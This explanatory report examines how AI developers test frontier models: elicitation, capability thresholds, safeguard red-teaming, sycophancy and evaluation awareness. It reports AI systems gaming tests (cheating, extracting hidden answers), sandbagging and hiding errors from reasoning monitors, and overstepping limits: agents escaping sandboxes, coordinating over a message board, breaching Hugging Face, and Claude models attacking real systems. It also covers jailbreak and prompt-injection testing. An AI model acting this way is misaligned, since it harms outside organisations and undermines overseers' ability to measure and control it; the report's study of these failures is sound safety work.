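*CyberDualEval* (2026), a set of cybersecurity tests, records refusals separately from failures at each stage of a task. When a filter flags a request, Anthropic's service may switch from Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 5 and continue. *CyberDualEval* stops the run at that point and records a refusal, so that Opus 5's results aren't counted as Opus 5.5's.

### Bringing out the full ability

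A model that works on long tasks needs software, which testers call a harness, to give it tools, store its notes and let it retry when something fails. According to OpenAI, a model may finish a task in a good harness that it never completes in a simpler one. GPT-5.5 did better on simulated networks when its harness condensed earlier work and kept the relevant parts available. Testers who use a weak harness can therefore miss an ability entirely, and an attacker could build a better harness.

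Test results also depend on how much computing a model can use. In one set of cyber tests, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI recommends describing such a result as a lower bound, because nobody has yet found where the improvement stops.

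The material that testers give a model at the start also affects its results. In *CyberDualEval*, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek succeeded at 15 of 27 tasks of one type when testers gave it little material, and at 26 of 27 when they gave it more. If real attackers would have that material, the higher figure is the relevant one.

Making too few attempts has a similar effect. If a model solves a task in 5% of its attempts, a tester who tries once will probably see it fail, but one who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of seeing at least one success, provided the attempts are independent. A run of failures, like a run of years without an accident, proves little, because after 20 failures the success rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%.

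Whether a 5% success rate is dangerous depends on the money, time and materials each attempt takes. In cybersecurity, an attacker can often see at once whether an attempt worked and then try again. If each attempt costs $20, a success costs $400 on average, which is why OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate. In a laboratory, where one attempt may take weeks and use up scarce materials, a 5% success rate is much less useful to an attacker.

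No amount of elicitation is obviously enough, but a reasonable standard is for the developer to put in at least as much effort as the attacker in the threat model could. However, the developer has little commercial reason to continue elicitation, because each improvement to the test harness brings the model closer to a threshold that could delay its release.

### Scoring the runs and comparing them with the threshold

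Testers then have to check that the model did the tasks it got credit for, because it may have found a shortcut that passes the automated scoring instead. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle software tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After people reviewed the successes and removed those that came from reward hacking, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

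A model may also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, another testing group, gave GPT-5.5 information suggesting that high scores might block its release or cause its developer to remove some of its abilities. OpenAI reports that the model still answered correctly, although in about half of these cases it showed signs of recognising a test.

Finally, the developer compares the results with its threshold. Before seeing the results, it should set the score that counts as crossing the threshold, as OpenAI does for its automated tests. Otherwise it can always find a reason to dismiss a high score. It should also treat the score as a lower bound on what the model can do. If a model scores just under the threshold and would have done better with a larger budget, the developer has not ruled out that the model crosses it.

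### What a set of questions can establish

Written questions are the cheapest way to test for dangerous capabilities. In October 2026, the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions on subjects such as designing and making molecules. Scale built it with CAISSI, the US government's centre for AI testing and standards. Experts chose the questions, and evaluators with doctorate-level training reviewed them. The questions are realistic and their answers could serve a good or a bad purpose, whereas most earlier tests used openly harmful requests.

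Scale ran about 30 frontier models on DualChem. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the models generally answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. They usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose. Scale's researchers had expected the models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

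Because Scale keeps the questions private, models are less likely to have seen them in training. A developer with access could test a new model on them soon after training and again after each change, which would keep the evidence current. DualChem can also show which models have more knowledge of this kind of chemistry and whether they withhold it.

A written test cannot establish how much damage a person could do with the answers. A score of 67% does not show whether the questions the model missed cover the steps that stop novices in practice. The score's meaning also depends on how well people do on the same test. A model's 67% is remarkable if trained chemists with a search engine score 40%, but not if they score 95%. A correct answer also helps only someone who can act on it, and a written test does not measure that ability.

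### What long tasks can establish

METR's main test comes closer to real work. It consists of over 100 software tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day. METR works out how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer, and estimates the length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

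In November 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Although the range was wide, METR could still use the estimate to conclude that the model was a low-risk, incremental improvement with respect to the two dangers it was assessing: automated AI research and models that spread beyond human control.

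By June 2026 the same measure no longer gave a usable answer for GPT-5.6 Sol. In its report on the model, METR (2026) found a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested on the same harness. It defined cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task did not allow. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimate then depended on what METR did with such attempts:

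| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* pointed out that 11.3 hours put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6. By contrast, 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. None of the three ways of scoring cheating is right in general. A model that cheats might also have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the model did not do. Discarding it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

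METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities both suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That was probably the right judgement, but a trend is least informative about models that depart from it, and those are the models a developer most needs to catch.

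Cheating may since have become a smaller problem for some developers. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, tested models in 25 scenarios and found cheating rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. The low figure is encouraging if Gray Swan detected most of the cheating. METR had warned in June that it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection.

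### What a trial with people can establish

A controlled trial with people measures marginal risk more directly than either kind of test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of its kind. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

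The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus used in gene therapy. The staff gave the participants goals but no instructions, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

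Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant, and two more successes in the AI group would have reversed its direction. On growing cells alone, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. It suggested that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a wide interval running from a moderate decrease to a 2.6-fold increase. The invented example of biological attacks uses this estimate. People with AI also got further, with a larger share of them than of the other group completing each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps.

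These results support a modest benefit from the models of mid-2025, but they are much weaker evidence against a large benefit on the whole sequence. The researchers planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

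The trial is better evidence of how to test a model released in 2026 than of how dangerous that model is. Its participants used systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 available only for the last few weeks. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate. The trial also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, which could be the hardest parts for a real attacker.

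The trial still gives reason to doubt that high test scores mean real danger. The models already did better than experts on some written biology tests, yet participants often could not get correct DNA sequences or reagents out of them, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A developer cannot assume that the gap between test scores and practical help is still as wide for newer models. It could repeat the trial to find out, but that takes months, and by then it may have released or replaced the model.

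### When a test no longer separates models

A question set is most useful when a model does badly on it. If the model cannot answer questions essential to some step, even after testers have tried hard to bring out its ability, it probably cannot help much with that step. Once a model answers nearly every question correctly, the test is saturated, and the developer knows only that the model is at least as good as the test can measure.

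*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), examined this problem with item response theory. This statistical method from educational testing estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates stronger candidates from weaker ones. A question that every model gets right cannot show which models are stronger. The study found that many biology tasks were no longer informative. A set of harder tasks still separated the models, and recent progress was concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter for real-world risks. An average over all the tasks can hide that progress, because scores on the easy ones can barely rise any further.

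A saturated test can no longer show that a model is safe, although the laboratory trial suggests that saturation does not prove the model is dangerous. The developer can then write harder tests, run a trial with people, or treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold and apply the stronger safeguards. OpenAI has taken the last approach for some models. This approach is easiest when the safeguards already exist and becomes very difficult at the Critical threshold, which requires safeguards during development as well.

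Harder tests create risks of their own. OpenAI's cyber evaluations included ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that require a model to find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, so the test was not going to become saturated soon. Some of the tasks may have had no known solution. These unsolved tasks were a major reason why OpenAI's agents, which are models that act through software tools, attacked another company in July 2026.

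### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, resulted from routine tests of two OpenAI models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, played a more active part.

OpenAI had meant to contain the tests in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. The agents could run programs there, but they were not supposed to have free access to the internet or contact with agents on other tasks. They could get software packages only through an internal service. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had switched off the filters against dangerous cyber activity to measure the models' full ability.

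The agents found previously unknown flaws in the package service and used the service to reach the internet and leave each other messages. They then looked for ways to cheat on their tasks and guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into its systems, took credentials and copied private code. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of an outside inquiry by METR and Redwood Research. Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task, and they spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it.

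OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that many agents already had the correct answer but believed that the program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the attack added nothing to their scores. During the incident, 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved.

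OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service in this way, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After the service broke down on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

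Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it had reported it to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's security monitoring detected unusual activity on 19 July, and the company linked it to the attack the next day. California sued OpenAI over the incident in November, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

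The sandbox failed most visibly, but the missing monitoring seems less excusable. OpenAI already had programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and it ran them on much of its training and internal work but not on these evaluations. A filter that blocks cyber activity would have spoiled the measurement, but a monitor that stops the agents when they leave the test would not have made them less able at the task.

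OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because the company already knew about the incident when it improved its monitoring. The company now requires such monitoring for training and evaluations in which models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It has also strengthened its sandboxes and restricted internet access. When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

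These changes have not ended the problem. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* that one OpenAI research model had tried to get past its sandbox's limits and another had tried to mislead the AI models grading it.

### Anthropic's breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own cyber evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in three incidents, Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations while trying to solve an exercise. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed.

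In Anthropic's exercises, the models could get online without defeating a barrier. Anthropic told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the exercises. The usual filters were off, as in OpenAI's tests. In the worst of the three cases by Anthropic's first account, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database belonging to a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems.

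Anthropic at first described these cases as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, because the models appeared to believe that everything they encountered was part of the exercise. It later withdrew much of that defence. A closer analysis found that the models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and were willing to risk harm to finish the task. The company was most concerned about Mythos 5, which continued its attack in reruns even when researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

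The later assessment also added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the original search had missed. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records and found no others as severe. Nothing in its audits before release had indicated misbehaviour this serious. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, that model took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. A developer that runs such tests thousands of times can hardly rely on even the newer models to stop on their own.

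Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused cyber evaluations, then resumed them with a program that blocks attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It has also asked outside testers who use models with reduced cyber safeguards to:

- verify before each evaluation that the sandbox is sealed
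- confirm that every task has a solution in principle
- tell the model which systems it may and may not touch, as an instruction and not as a claim about the environment
- monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic while the test runs

Requiring tasks to have a solution addresses what drove OpenAI's agents. But it may make saturation harder to avoid, because testers must know a task can be solved before they can use it to measure abilities that no model has yet shown. Sealing the sandbox may cause a test to understate what a model can do, because some real attacks depend on the internet. In an incident that the UK AISI reported in August, its testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there.

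### Why a check before sale can come too late

A company could test every product before sale, as promised, and still have caused the Hugging Face attack. The model mainly responsible was never going to be a product, so a release check would not have applied to it. Its agents had begun to evade their restrictions during training in May, well before the evaluation in which they attacked Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios in November that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*.

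Capability evaluations are particularly risky because the developer takes a model whose abilities it does not yet know, removes safeguards, gives it tools and a large budget, and asks it to do something dangerous. To choose adequate containment, the developer would need to know how capable the model is, which the test is meant to find out. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that AI companies could no longer guarantee, with the systems then in place, that agents would stay inside their test environments.

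The developer can reduce this problem by testing in stages. A model that only answers written questions, without tools, has nothing to attack, and the results can help the developer decide how strong the containment for later tests must be. If the results are unclear, the developer can assume the highest level of capability consistent with them. Anthropic also asks its partners to have the model look for ways out of the sandbox before the evaluation starts, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. Training needs similar precautions, because a model can develop both the skill and the habit of evading its restrictions during training, before any evaluation is scheduled.

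## Testing safeguards and everyday behaviour

Once a developer knows what a model can do without safeguards, it has to test the product as people will use it. It needs to know how the product responds to a student with an essay to write, a person in despair, and a criminal who spends a week trying to get past the filters.

Testing each safeguard separately helps the developer see which ones work, but faults can also lie in how the safeguards fit together. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the UK AISI found ways to get harmful content into or out of the company's products without triggering the moderation system. Testing the model alone could not have revealed these faults.

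### Refusals, bias and vulnerable users

The simplest test is to give the product harmful requests and count the safe responses. A product that refused everything would get a perfect score, so the developer also needs to test harmless requests that look like harmful ones. Improving one result often worsens the other. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the share of safe responses to the most severe biology requests rose from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.8% for Astra, but the share of harmless biology questions refused also rose, from 1.1% to 2.2%.

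Suppose that 100 of every million biology questions are severe and the rest are harmless. At those rates, Astra would give five or six fewer unsafe answers than its predecessor and about 11,000 more wrongful refusals. That may still be an improvement, since one unsafe answer could matter more than thousands of wrongful refusals, but the developer needs both figures to judge. The real numbers would probably be lower, because test questions tend to be harder than ordinary ones.

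A model can also become more willing to help with both legitimate and harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but also refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it uses in the product, so the product's filters have to block more of the malicious requests that the model doesn't refuse.

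Some users get a harmful answer by changing the subject gradually or rephrasing a request until the model agrees. Anthropic argued in a paper of 13 November 2026 that single prompts and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves in such conversations, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. In Anthropic's longer test conversations, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations, changes that one overall score would have hidden.

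Bias rarely shows in a single answer. A tester can submit the same job application under two names, or ask for the best case for each side of a political dispute, and compare the results. This requires many pairs because a model's answers to the same prompt vary from run to run. Anthropic found Opus 5.5 slightly more even-handed on political prompts than its predecessor. Even-handedness is an imperfect goal, though, because a model should not treat a true claim and a false one alike.

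A developer needs stricter standards and separate tests for children. OpenAI trains Astra not to engage in romantic role-play with users it knows or predicts to be under 18, and tests the model in six areas, including eating disorders, self-harm and emotional reliance. It ran these tests with the protections for minors turned on. A developer also has to measure how often its product mistakes a 14-year-old for an adult, because the protections do not help a child the product fails to identify as a minor.

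People in distress may talk to a chatbot for hours without any single message showing that they are in danger. OpenAI therefore uses simulated users who hold long conversations about mental health, self-harm or emotional reliance, and it scores every reply instead of only the last. This catches models whose replies are good at first but gradually get worse. However, how realistic the simulated users can be is limited by how well their makers understand people in crisis.

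### What agents do without being asked

An agent can cause harm that nobody requested, for example by sending a private file to the wrong person or buying something without approval. OpenAI tested for this in realistic workplace applications such as email and sales software. The instructions were ambiguous, but every task could be completed safely.

GPT-5.6 Sol produced an unintended outcome 18.8% of the time, and Astra 3.4%. OpenAI then repeated the test with the instructions that users get by default, which tell the agent when to stop and ask for approval. Sol's rate fell to 8.0% but Astra's only to 3.0%, and Astra leaked data about as often as before. Instructions can prevent some careless behaviour, but they seem to help little once training has removed most of it.

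Another test measures whether the agent respects a barrier such as an "access denied" message. Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The barriers were mostly low-stakes, and the product has further controls that could stop many of these attempts.

### Average behaviour and the worst case

A developer can estimate how often ordinary users get a bad answer by measuring the failure rate on a representative sample of real requests. This rate is the right measure for problems such as wrongful refusals, because it shows roughly how many people they affect.

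A determined attacker needs only one prompt that works, so when testing against attacks, the developer should measure the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds and the effort needed to find the first success. In one of OpenAI's tests, an attacker gets a fixed number of attempts and adjusts to the model's replies, and the model passes only if every attempt fails.

The two measures can give very different results for prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read, hoping the agent will obey them. In OpenAI's own automated test, Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks. Gray Swan then tested it with 1,810 selected attacks, and in an estimated 8.5% of cases at least one attempt in 15 succeeded, down from 27.0% for Sol. A customer who saw only the first result would think the problem was almost solved. Repetition explains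 only part of the gap between the two results, because the tests also used different attacks.

Products also differ widely. In Gray Swan's public comparison, the chance that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia, according to UA.News.

### How many clean tests are enough

If a product fails on a fraction *p* of requests, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After such a clean run, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. The same rule limits what can be concluded about reactors from an accident-free record.

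| Independent trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures a day at 100 million similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 100 |

These are upper bounds, so the true rate could be much lower, or even zero. But 3,000 trials without a failure are not enough to rule out 100,000 failures a day.

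An attacker can also exploit a small failure rate by trying many times. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A program can make 1,000 attempts in an afternoon unless the product limits how fast one account can send requests or blocks accounts that keep trying.

Both calculations assume that trials are independent, which they often aren't. If a developer writes 30 questions and rewords each one 100 times, it has 3,000 trials that may contain little more information than 30. In that extreme case, a test with no failures is still consistent with a failure rate of nearly 10%. For attacks, the 63% estimate can be too high or too low. An attacker who sends the same failed prompt 1,000 times may do little better than one who sends it once, while one who learns from each refusal may have a much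 higher chance of success than 63%.

The 3/*n* rule also covers only requests like those in the test. A test in English that finds no failures gives no bound on the failure rate in Swahili, and requests collected in spring do not include a trick that spreads among users in summer. Developers often test the riskiest requests more heavily, which finds more failures for the same effort. OpenAI, for instance, builds some test sets from conversations that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the resulting error rates do not represent average use.

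For very rare failures, the accuracy of the grader that identifies them can matter more than the number of trials. If an automated grader misses half of the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles to 6/*n*. A grader that wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000 would raise about 3,000 false alarms over 3 million trials, and people would have to check them before reporting that the run found no failures.

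### The attack on Astra's safeguards

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one GPU for about 23 years, for one part of its automated search for jailbreaks, which are prompts or methods that get a model past its safeguards. The estimate includes the computing used by the model under attack but not by the programs attacking it. OpenAI was most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one.

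The attackers were mostly other AI systems. They retried known jailbreaks, varied them systematically and looked for new ones. Many could read the model's reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard rules, which outsiders cannot see. The known cyber jailbreaks and their variations did not lead to a working exploit on the tests OpenAI used, but the search for new ones found jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI added protections against them and continued testing.

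Four private firms also attacked the safeguards. They could see which stage of the system had blocked a request, so they could probe weak points more efficiently than an ordinary user. OpenAI assessed any jailbreak they submitted by how many more forbidden requests it unlocked, and then by how much of the model's skill remained. The second measure is sensible because some jailbreaks make the model's answers useless. None of the firms found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria.

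This is good evidence that Astra's safeguards are hard to defeat, but OpenAI expects any model of this type to have some universal jailbreaks. GPU-hours measure the effort put into the search, not the share of possible attacks it covered. The firms' clean result also depends on the access they had and on how OpenAI defines a serious jailbreak. OpenAI's own attackers, who could see more, did find new ones.

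In 2025, OpenAI reported spending more than 5,000 person-hours testing its biological safeguards over three campaigns. The UK AISI, which helped test them, could keep attacking because OpenAI had disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts. By the end, finding an attack that evaded all the moderation triggered so many warnings that a real attacker would probably have lost their account before finding one. A developer therefore needs to test with bans disabled to find out whether an attack exists, and also to estimate whether anyone could develop it unnoticed.

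### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

All these tests check for problems the developer already has in mind. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that had done well in testing but flattered its users, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. The updated model also endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites Bloomberg for a case in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder.

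OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for responses that users gave a thumbs-up. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The update generally did well on automated tests of abilities such as mathematics, coding and chat. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

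OpenAI also has experienced staff chat with each new model before launch. Some of them said the update "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly named sycophancy. The update's metrics were good, and OpenAI launched it despite these few people's concerns, mainly because users had liked the model. The company later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was a particularly weak check for flattery, because people may well give better ratings to a model that flatters them. Flattery could therefore raise the score that was meant to detect it. Running more tests of other behaviour would not have helped either, since even 3 million clean results on those tests would set no upper limit on how often the model flatters users.

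The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems with behaviour, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the metrics looked good and the only evidence was a tester's judgement. It added tests for sycophancy, planned to let volunteers try some models early, and said it would announce even subtle updates. The change to launch decisions seems the most valuable, because a test for sycophancy won't catch the next unexpected fault. But it works only if managers will delay a popular product because an experienced tester feels uneasy about it.

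### When a model recognises a test

Tests also become less informative if a model behaves differently in them than in use. A model may do so if it recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. A model can develop it without being taught what a test looks like, because developers train models on many artificial tasks and more capable models are better at noticing details that do not fit.

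The 2026 figures are often higher, but they come from different measurements and are not directly comparable. Apollo found signs of evaluation awareness in the written reasoning of 50.6% of its samples from Astra at the highest reasoning effort. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

Anthropic also has an investigator examine each test transcript with tools for reading the model's internal states, and a judge scores how far awareness of the test affected what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, by this measure, awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. It objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how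 much. Without that information, readers know the test results are distorted but cannot correct for it.

Models may behave better when they think they are being tested, and there is some evidence for this. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of being tested, certain kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with Anthropic that the effect was not yet distorting the results much.

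OpenAI found the opposite in a study published in November 2026. Its researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models handled warnings in a test and in similar real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

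Results depended most on what a model thought the test was for. Models that correctly guessed that they should respect the warnings did so 61.3% of the time. Models that thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions respected the warnings only 22.8% of the time, presumably because they took them for an attacker's trick. The researchers caution that they matched the tests to real cases only approximately and studied few models. Still, a high failure rate in such a test, like Sol's 64%, may overstate how often a model ignores warnings in real work, so a developer cannot correct for evaluation awareness simply by assuming that real behaviour is worse.

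### How far to trust written reasoning

Developers often detect evaluation awareness by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, and they use the same text to look for cheating or sabotage. This method works only while the text reflects what drives the model's behaviour. OpenAI's results for Astra suggest that the method is becoming less reliable.

OpenAI asked its models to follow arbitrary rules in their reasoning, such as alternating between capital and small letters, while solving unrelated problems. In medium-length reasoning (about 1,000 tokens), GPT-5.5 did this 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. A model that can control its reasoning this well could also leave incriminating information out of it.

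OpenAI then told the models to answer questions about dangerous knowledge badly on purpose and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor reading their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring system, run on the full records, caught almost none from either model. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect Astra hiding its abilities in this way. This is a serious weakness for capability evaluations, because they depend on the model trying to answer well.

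These experiments mostly show what Astra can do when told to. OpenAI found it less likely than Sol to break security restrictions on its own. But in one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system and only mentioned that a monitor would read its reasoning. Astra wrote much less reasoning, and the monitor caught fewer of the attacks. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught all of them.

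OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, so a monitor can still read some of its reasoning on tasks that require a lot of it. On easier tasks, finding no suspicious reasoning is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, and counts of evaluation awareness based on the written reasoning are probably too low.

### Tests built from real use

One remedy is to make the test so similar to real work that the model cannot distinguish the two. OpenAI did this for Astra with 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. It removed the last turn of each conversation and had Astra produce a new one, while another model simulated the software tools' responses. A monitor then checked for misbehaviour.

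On the same tasks, Astra received 34 flags and Sol received 73 for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without approval. Neither model received a flag at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for actions that are part of a broader harmful plan. By the 3/*n* rule, the rate of highest-level flags could still be as high as about one in 18,000 tasks, even if the tasks are independent and representative.

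The simulation was fairly realistic. When OpenAI showed a judge model the simulated ending beside the real one, the judge mistook the simulation for the real one 42.6% of the time, against the 50% expected if they were indistinguishable. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model had shown this awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that Astra behaved better only because it recognised it was being tested, though OpenAI could exclude only the tasks in which a model had expressed that awareness in words.

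Small inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can also let a model detect that it is being tested, and newer models may detect a simulation that earlier ones did not, as Infobae notes. Past conversations are a poor guide to uses that do not exist yet. A company's own engineers ask models for different things than the public does, so OpenAI treats this simulation mainly as evidence about internal risk.

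Anthropic tried something similar with Claude Opus 4.8, which mentioned tests in its reasoning more often than recent models did. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the company relied on an internal trial and on simulated environments that it believed the model could not distinguish from real use. In his view, Anthropic had recognised that the ordinary evaluations were mostly useless and had stopped depending on them. That seems too harsh, since fixed tests can still show whether a new version has become worse in a known way, but a case for safety cannot rely much on them if the model recognises them.

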